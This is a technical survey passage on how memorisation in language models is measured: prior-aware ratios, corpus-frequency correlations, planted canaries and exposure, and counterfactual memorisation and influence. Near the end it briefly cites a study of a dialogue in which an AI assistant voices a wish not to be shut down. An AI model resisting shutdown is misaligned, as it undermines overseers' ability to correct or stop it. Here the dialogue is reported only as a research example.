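Some texts have no matched controls. Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are almost certainly all in the training data of every large model, which leaves no unseen ones for comparison. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* needs no unseen text because it takes its baseline from the model being tested.

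The starting point is that some suffixes are common everywhere. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the likely reason is that John Doe is a standard placeholder name. Let P(s | p) be the probability of the suffix s after its own prefix p, and let P(s) be its average probability over prefixes in general. A training sequence is Prior-Aware memorised if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

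where m and n are thresholds. The first condition is ordinary extractability, and the second requires the suffix to be much more probable after its own prefix than elsewhere.

Nobody can average over every possible prefix, so the researchers draw c prefixes q₁ to q_c at random from the training data and use

P(s) ≈ [P(s | q₁) + P(s | q₂) + … + P(s | q_c)] / c

They use 5,000 prefixes and repeat the procedure five times. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is at most 1/(4c), so with 5,000 prefixes the standard error is at most about 0.007. That is far larger than the probability that 50 particular tokens follow an unrelated prefix. For long suffixes, the bound is therefore almost useless for judging the accuracy of the ratio.

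To validate the measure, the researchers compared it with counterfactual memorisation, which is how much worse a model does on an example when its training data omit that example. They took 50 sequences ending in a name from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without each one in turn. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In this experiment, though, both quantities were calculated by subtracting a baseline from the same number, the average logarithm of P(s | p) in the model trained on everything. The baselines were different, but part of the correlation would appear even if they were unrelated. The paper recommends the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a replacement for the counterfactual score.

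For the largest OPT and Llama models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. Among 1,000 sequences that occur only once in the Pile, a large public training set, about 40% failed. The paper concludes that much of what earlier work called memorisation is models producing statistically common text.

These percentages depend on n, which the researchers set using a short list of stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They cut each phrase in half, computed the ratio and took the average. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The standard is also odd because the second half of a stock phrase is far more probable after the first half than after random text. For 50-token suffixes, only 4 to 29 sequences qualified as memorised across the thresholds they tried, so the percentages for long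 text are based on very few cases.

Some of the printed scores are also hard to believe. The passage "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of 3.0, which would mean the model is only three times as likely to write the Watergate prosecutor's name there as after a randomly chosen web page.

Even with perfect estimates, P(s) would correct for suffixes that are common everywhere, but not for suffixes that follow predictably from their prefix. The integers from 48,236 to 48,260 almost never follow a random passage, but they follow the integers up to 48,235 with near certainty, so the ratio is enormous and the list counts as memorised. The measure therefore does not distinguish a stored suffix from one the model produces by following a rule. It does work for cases like the John Doe one, which may be the most common kind when the suffix is a short name.

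### Frequencies in the training corpus

Distributional memorisation also compares the model with a statistical baseline, but it is measured over a whole task instead of a single text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to answers and the frequencies of related phrases in its training data.

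One method pairs phrases from a task's questions with phrases of similar meaning from its answers. It counts how often both phrases of a pair occur in the same training document and divides that by how often the question phrase occurs at all, which gives a crude baseline for predicting the answer phrase from the question phrase. It then ranks the pairs by this baseline and by the language model's probabilities, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a variant whose baseline predicts each token from the longest preceding context that occurs in the training data.

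Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The correlation was strongest on trivia questions, above 0.35 for three-word phrases, and it increased with model size. They found no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics problems. On translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that do not occur in the training data.

The approach takes little enough compute to apply to a full training corpus, but its definition of "memorisation" is loose. A model may answer a trivia question well because thousands of documents state the fact, as with the San Francisco zip code. Its probabilities will then follow the frequencies, even if it has stored none of those documents. A high correlation shows that performance on the task depends on how often the facts appeared, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised any particular text.

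### Completing text that was removed from training

All comparisons with unseen text assume that a researcher can tell which texts the model has not seen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed how difficult that is. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then tested whether a model given the first 25 tokens of each training document would produce the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. When the researchers deleted those sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, it still completed about 40% of them.

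Many of the surviving examples that Liu and colleagues print come from templates. Genealogy pages repeat the same question about where different families came from, and study guides end in citation lines that differ only in title and date. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of these examples and found near-duplicates of every one.

They then filtered more aggressively, removing any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. This discarded about 31% of the training data. The model trained on the remaining data still completed roughly 1% of the sequences, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found none that required more than reconstructing neighbouring text or continuing a recognisable pattern.

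In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as a blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at random, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes most of the tokens. After brief further training on only the damaged copies, many of the models could complete the original text. A model with only half a billion parameters could do this after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

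Cooper and colleagues cite this paper as an example of work that treats extraction as unreliable evidence of memorisation, a conclusion they think is too strong. They object that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates of training data from the texts they treated as non-members. Under Cooper and colleagues' tolerant definition, a text with a near-duplicate in the training data is a member, so completing it can be ordinary memorisation.

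The two papers disagree less about the facts than this exchange suggests. Liu and colleagues themselves reported the near-duplicates, and they say they are criticising the practice of defining membership by shared runs of tokens. They also found that most of the texts that models complete were in the training data. Their results do not undermine the matched comparison, because an undetected near-duplicate among the controls only makes that test more conservative.

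Whether a text counts as a member of the training data depends heavily on how many edits the test tolerates. For near-verbatim extraction from books, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits. A copy with scrambled capitals differs from the original in far more tokens than that. If the training data contained only such copies, the same tolerance would class the original as a non-member, even though training on them is enough for a model to reproduce it. A tolerance wide enough to cover these copies would also count many unrelated texts as members.

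Deleting any one genealogy page leaves thousands of very similar pages, so the deleted page is still a member under the tolerant definition. The model completes it by inserting a surname that is already in the prefix. Classifying the page as a member does not show whether the model stored the template word for word or learned a rule for filling it in.

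## Exposure: how highly a planted secret ranks among its alternatives

A matched comparison needs unseen text that resembles the text being tested, and such text is hard to find. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by planting a random string, called a canary, in the training data. The strings they could have planted instead serve as the controls.

### Ranking a nine-digit number

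The researcher first chooses a format with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. Let R be the set of all possible fillings, which here has a billion members. The researcher draws one filling at random, adds the completed sentence to the training data one or more times, and trains the model as usual. The next step is to compute the model's loss on the sentence with every filling in R and sort the results from lowest to highest. The canary's rank is its place in that list, and its exposure is

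exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of fillings. For a billion fillings, log₂|R| is about 29.9.

| Rank of the planted number | log₂(rank) | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 (the median) | 28.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 | 0 |

Exposure measures how much the model helps someone guess the number. Without the model, a guesser needs about half a billion attempts on average. A guesser who tries the fillings in order of the model's loss needs a number of attempts equal to the canary's rank. At rank 1,000, the model cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 500,000, or about 18.9 bits. Exposure is always one bit more than this reduction because Carlini and colleagues dropped a constant to simplify the formula, so the median rank has an exposure of 1 rather than 0.

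In one example, Carlini and colleagues trained a small character-level model on five megabytes of financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". They scored the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit strings in place of the number, and the planted number ranked first. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit.

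### Why the choice has to be random

A model may assign higher probability to some numbers, such as 123456789 or those with repeated digits, without having trained on the canary. These differences affect which fillings rank highest, but they don't make a random draw more likely to pick one of those fillings. If the canary had no effect on the model, it would be equally likely to take any of the billion places, and it would rank k or better with probability k/|R|.

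The canary's rank divided by |R| is the conformal p-value p̂ from the matched comparison, with every alternative in R as a control, so exposure is −log₂ p̂. A canary that the model wasn't trained on has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching an exposure of 10 bits or more. Its average exposure is about 1.4 bits, so an exposure of 1 or 2 bits is no evidence of memorisation.

Random choice therefore solves the baseline problem. Nothing else in the training data depends on which number the researcher drew, so no general pattern in those data can favour it. A high rank can only come from training on the canary or from a lucky draw, which the p-value already allows for.

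The argument fails if someone starts with a real text and invents the alternatives afterwards. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that nobody drew the real text at random from that set, and that its publication may have influenced other texts in the training data. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses the valid form of the argument to test whether a model trained on a particular dataset. The dataset's owner inserts a random watermark and later compares it with others they could have inserted instead.

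### When there are too many alternatives to score

One of the original experiments used canaries of eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735, which allows more than 10⁴³ fillings, too many to score. But exposure depends only on the fraction of fillings whose loss is no higher than the canary's, and researchers can estimate that fraction from a random sample. If 40 of 10,000 sampled fillings have a loss that low, the exposure is about −log₂(0.004), or 8 bits.

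Sampling works poorly for a strongly memorised canary, because the sample may contain no filling with a loss as low as the canary's. If a million samples contain none, the researcher learns only that the exposure is very probably above 18 bits. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the sampled losses. The area under the curve below the canary's loss estimates the fraction of all fillings with a loss that low. In the nine-digit example, a statistical test on a million samples found no significant difference between the curve and the sampled losses.

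The fitted estimate has no upper limit. In one network, a nine-digit canary had an estimated exposure of 38 bits, although the true maximum is 29.9. The excess indicates that the canary ranked first among the possible fillings by a wide margin. But such values depend on the extreme tail of the curve, where there are no samples and the test has little power to detect a bad fit.

### The original experiments

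Most of the original experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one step at a time. Carlini and colleagues tested whether memorisation is a by-product of overfitting, which begins when further training raises the loss on held-out text. They found that models memorised the canary while they were still getting better at predicting unseen text. To make a model overfit quickly, they trained it on 5% of the financial news. Held-out loss was lowest after ten passes through the data. Exposure rose rapidly up to that point and then stopped rising, even though the training loss kept falling. In another run, on 10% of the data, exposure had reached 3 bits after one pass and 8 after three.

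Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not reduce exposure. Exposure did fall with differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can change the parameters and adds random noise to the changes. The most accurate private model had an exposure of 2.8 bits and a held-out loss of 1.26, compared with 31.0 bits and 1.17 for ordinary training.

The number of repetitions needed for memorisation varied greatly. An English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary that appeared four times. In Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion model, a canary that appeared 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10 bits, which means it ranked above about 999 in every 1,000 alternatives. Carlini and colleagues describe the canary as a thousand times more likely than another random phrase,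 but exposure gives only its rank.

"The Secret Sharer" also tested whether high exposure made extraction possible. Its search algorithm extends the most probable partial strings first, and it found one nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every number. Across models, the search always succeeded when exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31.

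That threshold applies only to sets of about a billion fillings. In models trained on individual Enron employees' emails, the researchers measured the exposure of ten real credit card and social security numbers and extracted three. They recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits but not a card number with 36. There are about 10¹⁶ possible card numbers, so the maximum exposure for a card number is about 53 bits. An exposure of 13.3 bits is the highest possible for a four-digit code but corresponds to a rank of 100,000 for a nine-digit number.

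### First in the ranking but rarely in the output

Exposure ranks the canary only against other fillings of the same gap. Suppose a model gives the planted number a probability of one in a million after its prefix, and every other nine-digit number a lower probability. The canary has the maximum exposure, yet a user who samples from the model would need about 690,000 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it. Greedy decoding can also fail to produce it. In the example with 281265017, the most probable character after "The random number is" was 0, although the top-ranked number begins with 2.

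*The Canary's Echo* (2025) notes the same problem for audits of model-generated text. Canaries made of improbable text are unlikely to appear in ordinary output even when the model has memorised them. Exposure is therefore a poor guide to what users will see, but it can still be useful for studying a network's internals.

### Canaries in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use exposure, including outside language modelling. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements. Other researchers plant canaries but use different measures. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), for instance, plants random DNA sequences and combines scores for perplexity, extraction and membership.

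The most thorough recent examination is OpenAI's *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on tasks such as classifying bank customers' queries. Each canary contained a customer's name and a random four-digit code, which the model had to include in its answer. In one condition the code also appeared in the input, and in the other the researchers blacked it out. After fine-tuning, they hid the code from the input and ranked all 10,000 possible codes.

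When the code was visible in the input during training, the median exposure in a 20-billion-parameter model stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, but when the code was hidden, it reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. A model that can copy the code from its input can produce the right answer without storing it. When the input contained the code in an encoded form, such as binary, exposure generally fell between the two extremes. Memorisation therefore depends on how easily the model can work out the text from its context, as well as on how often the text appears.

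Exposure also depended on when a canary appeared in training and how often other canaries appeared. In a smaller model with a constant learning rate, moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. In the 20-billion-parameter model, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when all canaries appeared four times, but reached the ceiling when others appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that such results do not directly measure the risk to real private records. A high exposure is still good evidence that the model trained on that canary, but it does not show how strongly the model has memorised anything else.

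### Text that nobody planted

Some ordinary web pages already contain random strings. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, used cryptocurrency wallet addresses, shortened web links and hashes, which are random-looking strings that programs compute from data. Researchers know the rule that generates each kind, so they can produce alternatives after training. Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives for each real identifier, which caps exposure at 7 bits, and tested whether the real ones ranked higher than expected by chance.

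With 100 identifiers from each collection, the test correctly recognised every training collection it was tried on and gave no false positives on held-out data. A single identifier gave only a weak signal. For Pythia 12B, a real identifier from the training data had a lower loss than a generated one in about 59% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The method can therefore show that a model trained on a collection, but rarely that it memorised a particular string. The generated identifiers also have to match the real ones closely, since using the wrong capitalisation caused false positives.

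Natural prose has no such generating rule. For the news report about the Texas school, a researcher could swap in other names or paraphrase the sentences, but the journalist did not choose the originals at random from those alternatives. The true name might rank first because other articles connect that person with the school, and the original sentences might rank first because they read better than the paraphrases. In an extreme case, any model that can count would rank the sequence from 1 to 1000 above every other ordering of those numbers, so the formula would give it a very high exposure even without memorisation.

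The template page is an intermediate case. A researcher could rank the name on the page against other names that fit the same slot, which at least removes the effect of the shared wording. But unless somebody chose the name at random, a high rank could still come from what the model learned elsewhere.

### Whether canaries can stand in for ordinary text

Measuring canaries may not show how easily a model memorises ordinary text, because evidence suggests that memorisation depends on the kind of string. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that models memorise random strings more easily when the strings have higher entropy, meaning that each token is harder to predict from the others. This also held when the strings sat inside Wikipedia text.

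Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found a limit to that pattern. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 canaries and kept another 3,000 out of training for comparison. With fewer than 30 repetitions, random tokens were harder to identify as training data than strange but partly coherent text written by a language model. When the test was to complete the canary's last ten tokens, even more ordinary text gave the strongest signal. They trained only a small set of added parameters, and in further experiments the canary entropy that produced the most memorisation rose as that set grew. So no single kind of canary is the worst case for every model and test.

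Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, made a more direct comparison by examining where the information is stored. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories that appeared once each, plus 100 items that appeared 128 times each. In one setting the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they were stories with random tokens attached. The researchers then used two methods to find the neurons that the memorised sequences depended on, and disabled those neurons.

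With the better of the two methods, Ghosal and colleagues could remove the random sequences with little damage to the model's performance on other stories. The repeated natural stories were harder to remove, and trying to remove them did more damage with both methods. The researchers conclude that memorisation of natural text becomes entangled with the parts of the network that handle language in general. The models were small, and a better method might still separate the two. Even so, finding a canary in a few neurons gives little reason to expect a memorised news report to be stored as compactly.

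## Counterfactual memorisation: what changes when one example is left out

Exposure does not work for ordinary prose such as the report about the Texas school. A researcher can still measure directly how well a model predicts the report without having trained on it, by leaving the report out and training again. The report's counterfactual memorisation is the difference between how well the model predicts it after training with it and after training without it.

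The measure began in image classification. Feldman (2019) introduced it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why accurate classifiers fit even the mislabelled examples and outliers in their training data, which they should ignore according to standard learning theory.

### Memorising the label of a rare example

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "bird" to a photograph. Take a training algorithm A, a dataset S, and one example in S with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Feldman defines the amount of label memorisation as

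mem(A, S, i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) for h trained on S − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) for h trained on S without example i

Here h is the trained classifier, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random starting parameters. If the classifier labels a photograph correctly in 95% of runs that include it and 20% of runs that leave it out, the value is 0.75. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the value exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

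Photographs of birds fall into many subpopulations, which differ in species, angle and background. A few are common, and the many rare ones make up the "long tail". In any dataset, some subpopulations will have only one example. If a learning algorithm can't infer such an example's label from the rest of the data, it will either memorise the label or get it wrong.

Whether memorising helps depends on how common the subpopulation really is. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n will turn up again, and memorising its one example improves accuracy on all its future members. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising gains almost nothing. A single example looks the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to memorise the useless ones to avoid missing the useful ones. It also has to memorise some mislabelled examples, because the label on a lone example is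 more likely to be right than wrong.

Feldman calculates the added error for 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error, compared with 0.09/n if it were sure to come from the rarest subpopulation. An algorithm that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, which is large given that the lowest achievable error in this setting with ten classes is about 15%.

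The argument assumes that the algorithm cannot predict a rare case until it has seen one. If a general rule also covers the rare cases, the algorithm does not need to memorise anything. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) investigated how often that happens in real image datasets.

Retraining without each image in turn was impractical because it would take about five million training runs to cover 50,000 images with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each estimate. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so every image was present in some runs and absent from others. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for the smaller CIFAR-100.

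About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image improved accuracy on a particular test image. In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the matching test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. The errors this added on those test images accounted for nearly all of the accuracy lost across the whole test set. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but most of the weaker pairs were similar-looking images from different series.

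These results fit the long-tail theory well. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

Image classifiers fit almost all their training data, so the first term in Feldman's formula is usually close to 1 and the score is close to one minus the second term. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore argues that the score is misnamed, because it measures generalisation, or whether the model can label an example it has not seen. This is largely right for image classifiers, where a high score means little more than that the example is hard to predict from the other images. The objection has less force for language models,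 which correctly predict far fewer than 100% of the tokens in their training text.

### The definition for language models

A language model has no label to get right, so Zhang and colleagues replace the label with a measure of performance on a whole text. Let D be the full dataset, S a random subset of it, A(S) the model that results from training on S, and M(f, x) the performance of model f on text x. Then

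mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that do not

Models trained on subsets that include x are the IN models for x, and the others are its OUT models. What models learn about x from the rest of the dataset affects the average performance on x of both groups equally, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

Zhang and colleagues use per-token accuracy for M. At each position, they give the model the true preceding tokens and check whether its most probable next token is correct. The score for the text is the share of correct tokens. A wrong prediction does not affect later ones, as it can in a greedy extraction test.

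The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw m random subsets of the dataset, all the same size.
2. Train one model from scratch on each subset.
3. Measure the performance of every model on every text.
4. For each text, sort the models into IN and OUT and subtract the OUT average from the IN average.

The same m models are used for every text, and only the sorting in step 4 changes. The table shows this with invented accuracies for eight models and two texts, a news report and a template page.

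| Model | Trained on the report? | Accuracy on the report | Trained on the page? | Accuracy on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.62 | no | 0.90 |
| 2 | yes | 0.58 | yes | 0.93 |
| 3 | yes | 0.66 | no | 0.89 |
| 4 | yes | 0.54 | yes | 0.92 |
| 5 | no | 0.36 | yes | 0.94 |
| 6 | no | 0.33 | no | 0.91 |
| 7 | no | 0.38 | yes | 0.93 |
| 8 | no | 0.33 | no | 0.90 |

For the report, models 1 to 4 are IN and average 0.60, while models 5 to 8 are OUT and average 0.35, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.25. For the page, models 2, 4, 5 and 7 are IN and average 0.93, while the other four are OUT and average 0.90, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.03. All eight models predict the page much better than the report, but training on the page hardly improves their predictions of it.

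The example also shows why the method needs many models. With only models 4 and 7, the estimate for the report would be 0.16, and with only models 3 and 6 it would be 0.33. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a single pair of models trained on the two halves of a random split gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy.

### Which texts score high

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to about two million documents from each of RealNews, C4 and English Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each for 60 epochs (passes through the data) on a random quarter of the documents. Every document therefore had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models.

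The RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training text and 31.1% in held-out text. In Feldman's setting, the average memorisation value equals the gap between training and test accuracy, in expectation. By the same arithmetic, the average RealNews score should be around 0.165. The accuracy gaps for C4 and Wikipedia were almost the same. The documents that Zhang and colleagues print show how far individual scores can be from the average.

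| Document from RealNews | mem(x) |
|---|---|
| A bulletin on job discrimination, entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| An acknowledgement of traditional landowners in English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| A recipe for pork and vegetable soup | 0.58 |
| The report about the Texas school | 0.28 |
| Two notices about new stock options, identical apart from companies, dates and prices | 0.04 each |

Text in an unusual form, such as capitals, tables, lists and mixed languages, scored highest, followed by reports of specific events. Pages made from templates scored low, and scores generally fell as the number of near-duplicates rose. The pattern also held for whole websites. The United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, scored high, while a site that generates a similar page for every American zip code scored very low.

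A score of 0.28 seems reasonable for the school report, because OUT models could predict its ordinary phrasing but not its names and quotations. The high score of the bulletin in capitals is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the content or only the capital letters, which break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. A high score therefore does not mean that the model has stored anything a reader would consider information.

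Memorisation was highest for texts of middling difficulty. OUT models do worst on the hardest texts, but these texts scored low because the IN models could not learn them either. Many were badly formatted or in a foreign language. If IN models average 0.15 on a garbled page and OUT models average 0.12, the score is 0.03, the same as for the template page in the worked example. A low score can mean either that models do well on a text without training on it or that they fail to learn it even when they do train on it, so reports of mem(x) should include both averages.

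*Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) found the same with translation models. They trained 40 models for each of five language pairs, with one million sentence pairs apiece, and plotted the IN and OUT averages against each other. Some of the training pairs were plainly wrong. One matched "It is an international obligation" with a French sentence about an embargo, and models did badly on it whether or not they had trained on it. The pairs with high scores tended to contain smaller mismatches. In one, the French version of "Kenneth, what are you doing here?" left out the name. A model can learn that omission by training on the pair but is unlikely to predict it otherwise.

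### How stable the scores are

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the ranking of documents depends on which models are used. They split the 400 models into separate groups, ranked the documents with each group, and correlated the rankings. The correlation was poor for groups of six models but was close to 1 and had nearly levelled off for groups of 96. The ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the 192 are among the 400. Dankers and colleagues compared scores from two groups of 20 models with none in common and found a correlation of 0.94.

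Even when the ranking of two million documents is stable, the score of any one document can be uncertain. Suppose accuracy on a document varies between similar models with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 IN and 300 OUT models, the standard error of the score is 0.05 × √(1/100 + 1/300), or about 0.006. With an error of this size, we can easily tell the school report from the stock-option notices, but we cannot reliably separate a score of 0.03 from one of 0.04.

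### Influence on other texts

The same models can show how one training text affects predictions on another. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of a training text x on any text x′ as

infl(x ⇒ x′) = average of M(A(S), x′) over subsets S that contain x − average of M(A(S), x′) over subsets S that do not

We still sort the models by whether they trained on x, but now measure their performance on x′. When x′ is x, the formula becomes mem(x), so counterfactual memorisation is the influence of a text on itself. In the table of eight models, the four trained on the news report average 0.91 on the template page and the other four average 0.92. The influence of the report on the page is therefore −0.01, which is noise with so few models.

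For most held-out documents, no single training document made a noticeable difference. For a few, one or two training documents had a strong influence. Zhang and colleagues print these pairs of training and held-out documents from RealNews.

| infl(x ⇒ x′) | mem(x) | How the two documents are related |
|---|---|---|
| 0.378 | 0.378 | The same article at two versions of its web address |
| 0.121 | 0.165 | One agency report about Pope Benedict XVI on two websites |
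| 0.067 | 0.144 | Two versions of a report on an ice hockey match |
| 0.036 | 0.209 | Two reports of a turkey recall, one with far more detail |

The texts in the first pair are identical, so the influence equals the memorisation score. Influence then falls as the wording diverges. Zhang and colleagues saw no relation between the documents in pairs with an influence below 0.02.

Only training documents with fairly high memorisation scores had a strong influence on anything, but the largest influences were much weaker for documents scoring above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these documents are low-quality text that resembles nothing else, or that the held-out set, which is much smaller than the training set, contains nothing relevant to them. The low-quality documents correspond to Feldman's outliers, which a model memorises without improving its predictions elsewhere.

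Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, propose looking at all the influences on a text together. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B a thousand times on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records and computed the influence of every record on every other, using loss as the measure of performance. On average, the largest influence on a record was 9.1 times the second largest if the record had no near-duplicates, and 1.3 times if it had four. The ratio also made it possible to find copies that nobody had added deliberately. In a similar experiment with photographs, one image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-identical image had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

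### What influence adds to the question of abstraction

A high mem(x) shows that models learn something from x that the other texts do not supply, but it does not show what they learn. If only one training document explained a new notation for knitting patterns, with worked examples, IN models would predict that document well and OUT models would predict it badly, so its score would be high. An IN model could reach that accuracy by storing the wording or by learning the notation well enough to continue new patterns.

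Influence can help distinguish these possibilities. If training on the document improves predictions only on near-copies of it, the simpler explanation is that the model stored its wording. If training on it also improves predictions on new patterns that share none of its sentences, the model has learned something from it beyond its wording. The memorised photographs in Feldman and Zhang's weaker pairs are a modest example, since each improved the labelling of a different photograph. So a model can memorise a text in the counterfactual sense and also generalise from it.

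Almost all the strong influences that Zhang and colleagues found were between texts that shared much of their wording. They suspected that larger models would also show influence between texts that share only their meaning, and proposed testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

Some evidence from larger models points that way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined a dialogue in which an AI assistant expresses a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short runs of tokens with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion, the top sequences shared few tokens with the dialogue but were related to it more abstractly. However, the study estimated these influences with a mathematical approximation, without retraining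 the models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three such approximations on small models and found that the highest-ranked training examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. The result for the larger model is therefore suggestive, but weaker evidence than a retraining experiment would provide.

Weak influence is harder to interpret than strong influence because it can occur whether a model has learned a rule or a fixed string of words. A model learns to count from thousands of lists, so removing any one of them changes nothing, and the same is true of removing one copy of the Gretzky quotation.

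To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to remove a whole group of texts. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with grammar and with facts. For grammar, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences of one type, such as those with reflexive pronouns like "himself". The same design would probably settle the case of the quotation, because a model that had never seen any copy should not know the wording. With counting, a model might still count correctly when trained without any list that contains the numbers in the test, which would be good evidence that it had learned a rule.

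### What the score depends on

Counterfactual memorisation is relative to a performance measure, and the choice of measure can change the result substantially. Suppose OUT models give each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.6, and IN models give it 0.99. The correct token is always the most probable one, so both groups have 100% accuracy and mem(x) is zero. But the chance of sampling the whole passage is about one in 120 billion for OUT models and about 60% for IN models. A score based on loss would reflect this difference, as would the average probability per token (the geometric mean), which Dankers and colleagues use.

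Averaging over a document can also hide memorisation of a short passage. If a template page has 200 tokens and a person's name takes up three of them, memorising the name perfectly raises the page's score by at most 3/200, or 0.015. That is below the level at which Zhang and colleagues could see any pattern in their influence results, even though the name may be the only private information on the page. A researcher could use the same trained models to score the name alone.

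The score also depends on the fraction of the data in each subset. Suppose a document has one near-duplicate. With subsets of 25%, about three quarters of the document's OUT models were not trained on the near-duplicate, so the document can still score high. With subsets of 90%, most OUT models were trained on it, and the score would drop. An estimate from 25% subsets therefore describes training on a quarter of the data, and for texts with a few near-duplicates it may be higher than an estimate for the full dataset.

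Average counterfactual memorisation can fall as models grow, contrary to the findings on extraction. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) computed Feldman's score for image networks of different depths. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then declined slightly. By then, accuracy on training images was about 100% while accuracy on unseen images kept improving, so the gap between them, which the average score measures, had to shrink. The scores of most individual images also fell, but those of some, especially ambiguous and mislabelled ones, kept rising with size. On ImageNet, where training accuracy never reached 100%, the average rose throughout. The average need not fall for language models either, as long as they predict their training text imperfectly. If it does fall, the larger model may simply be better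 at predicting unseen text.

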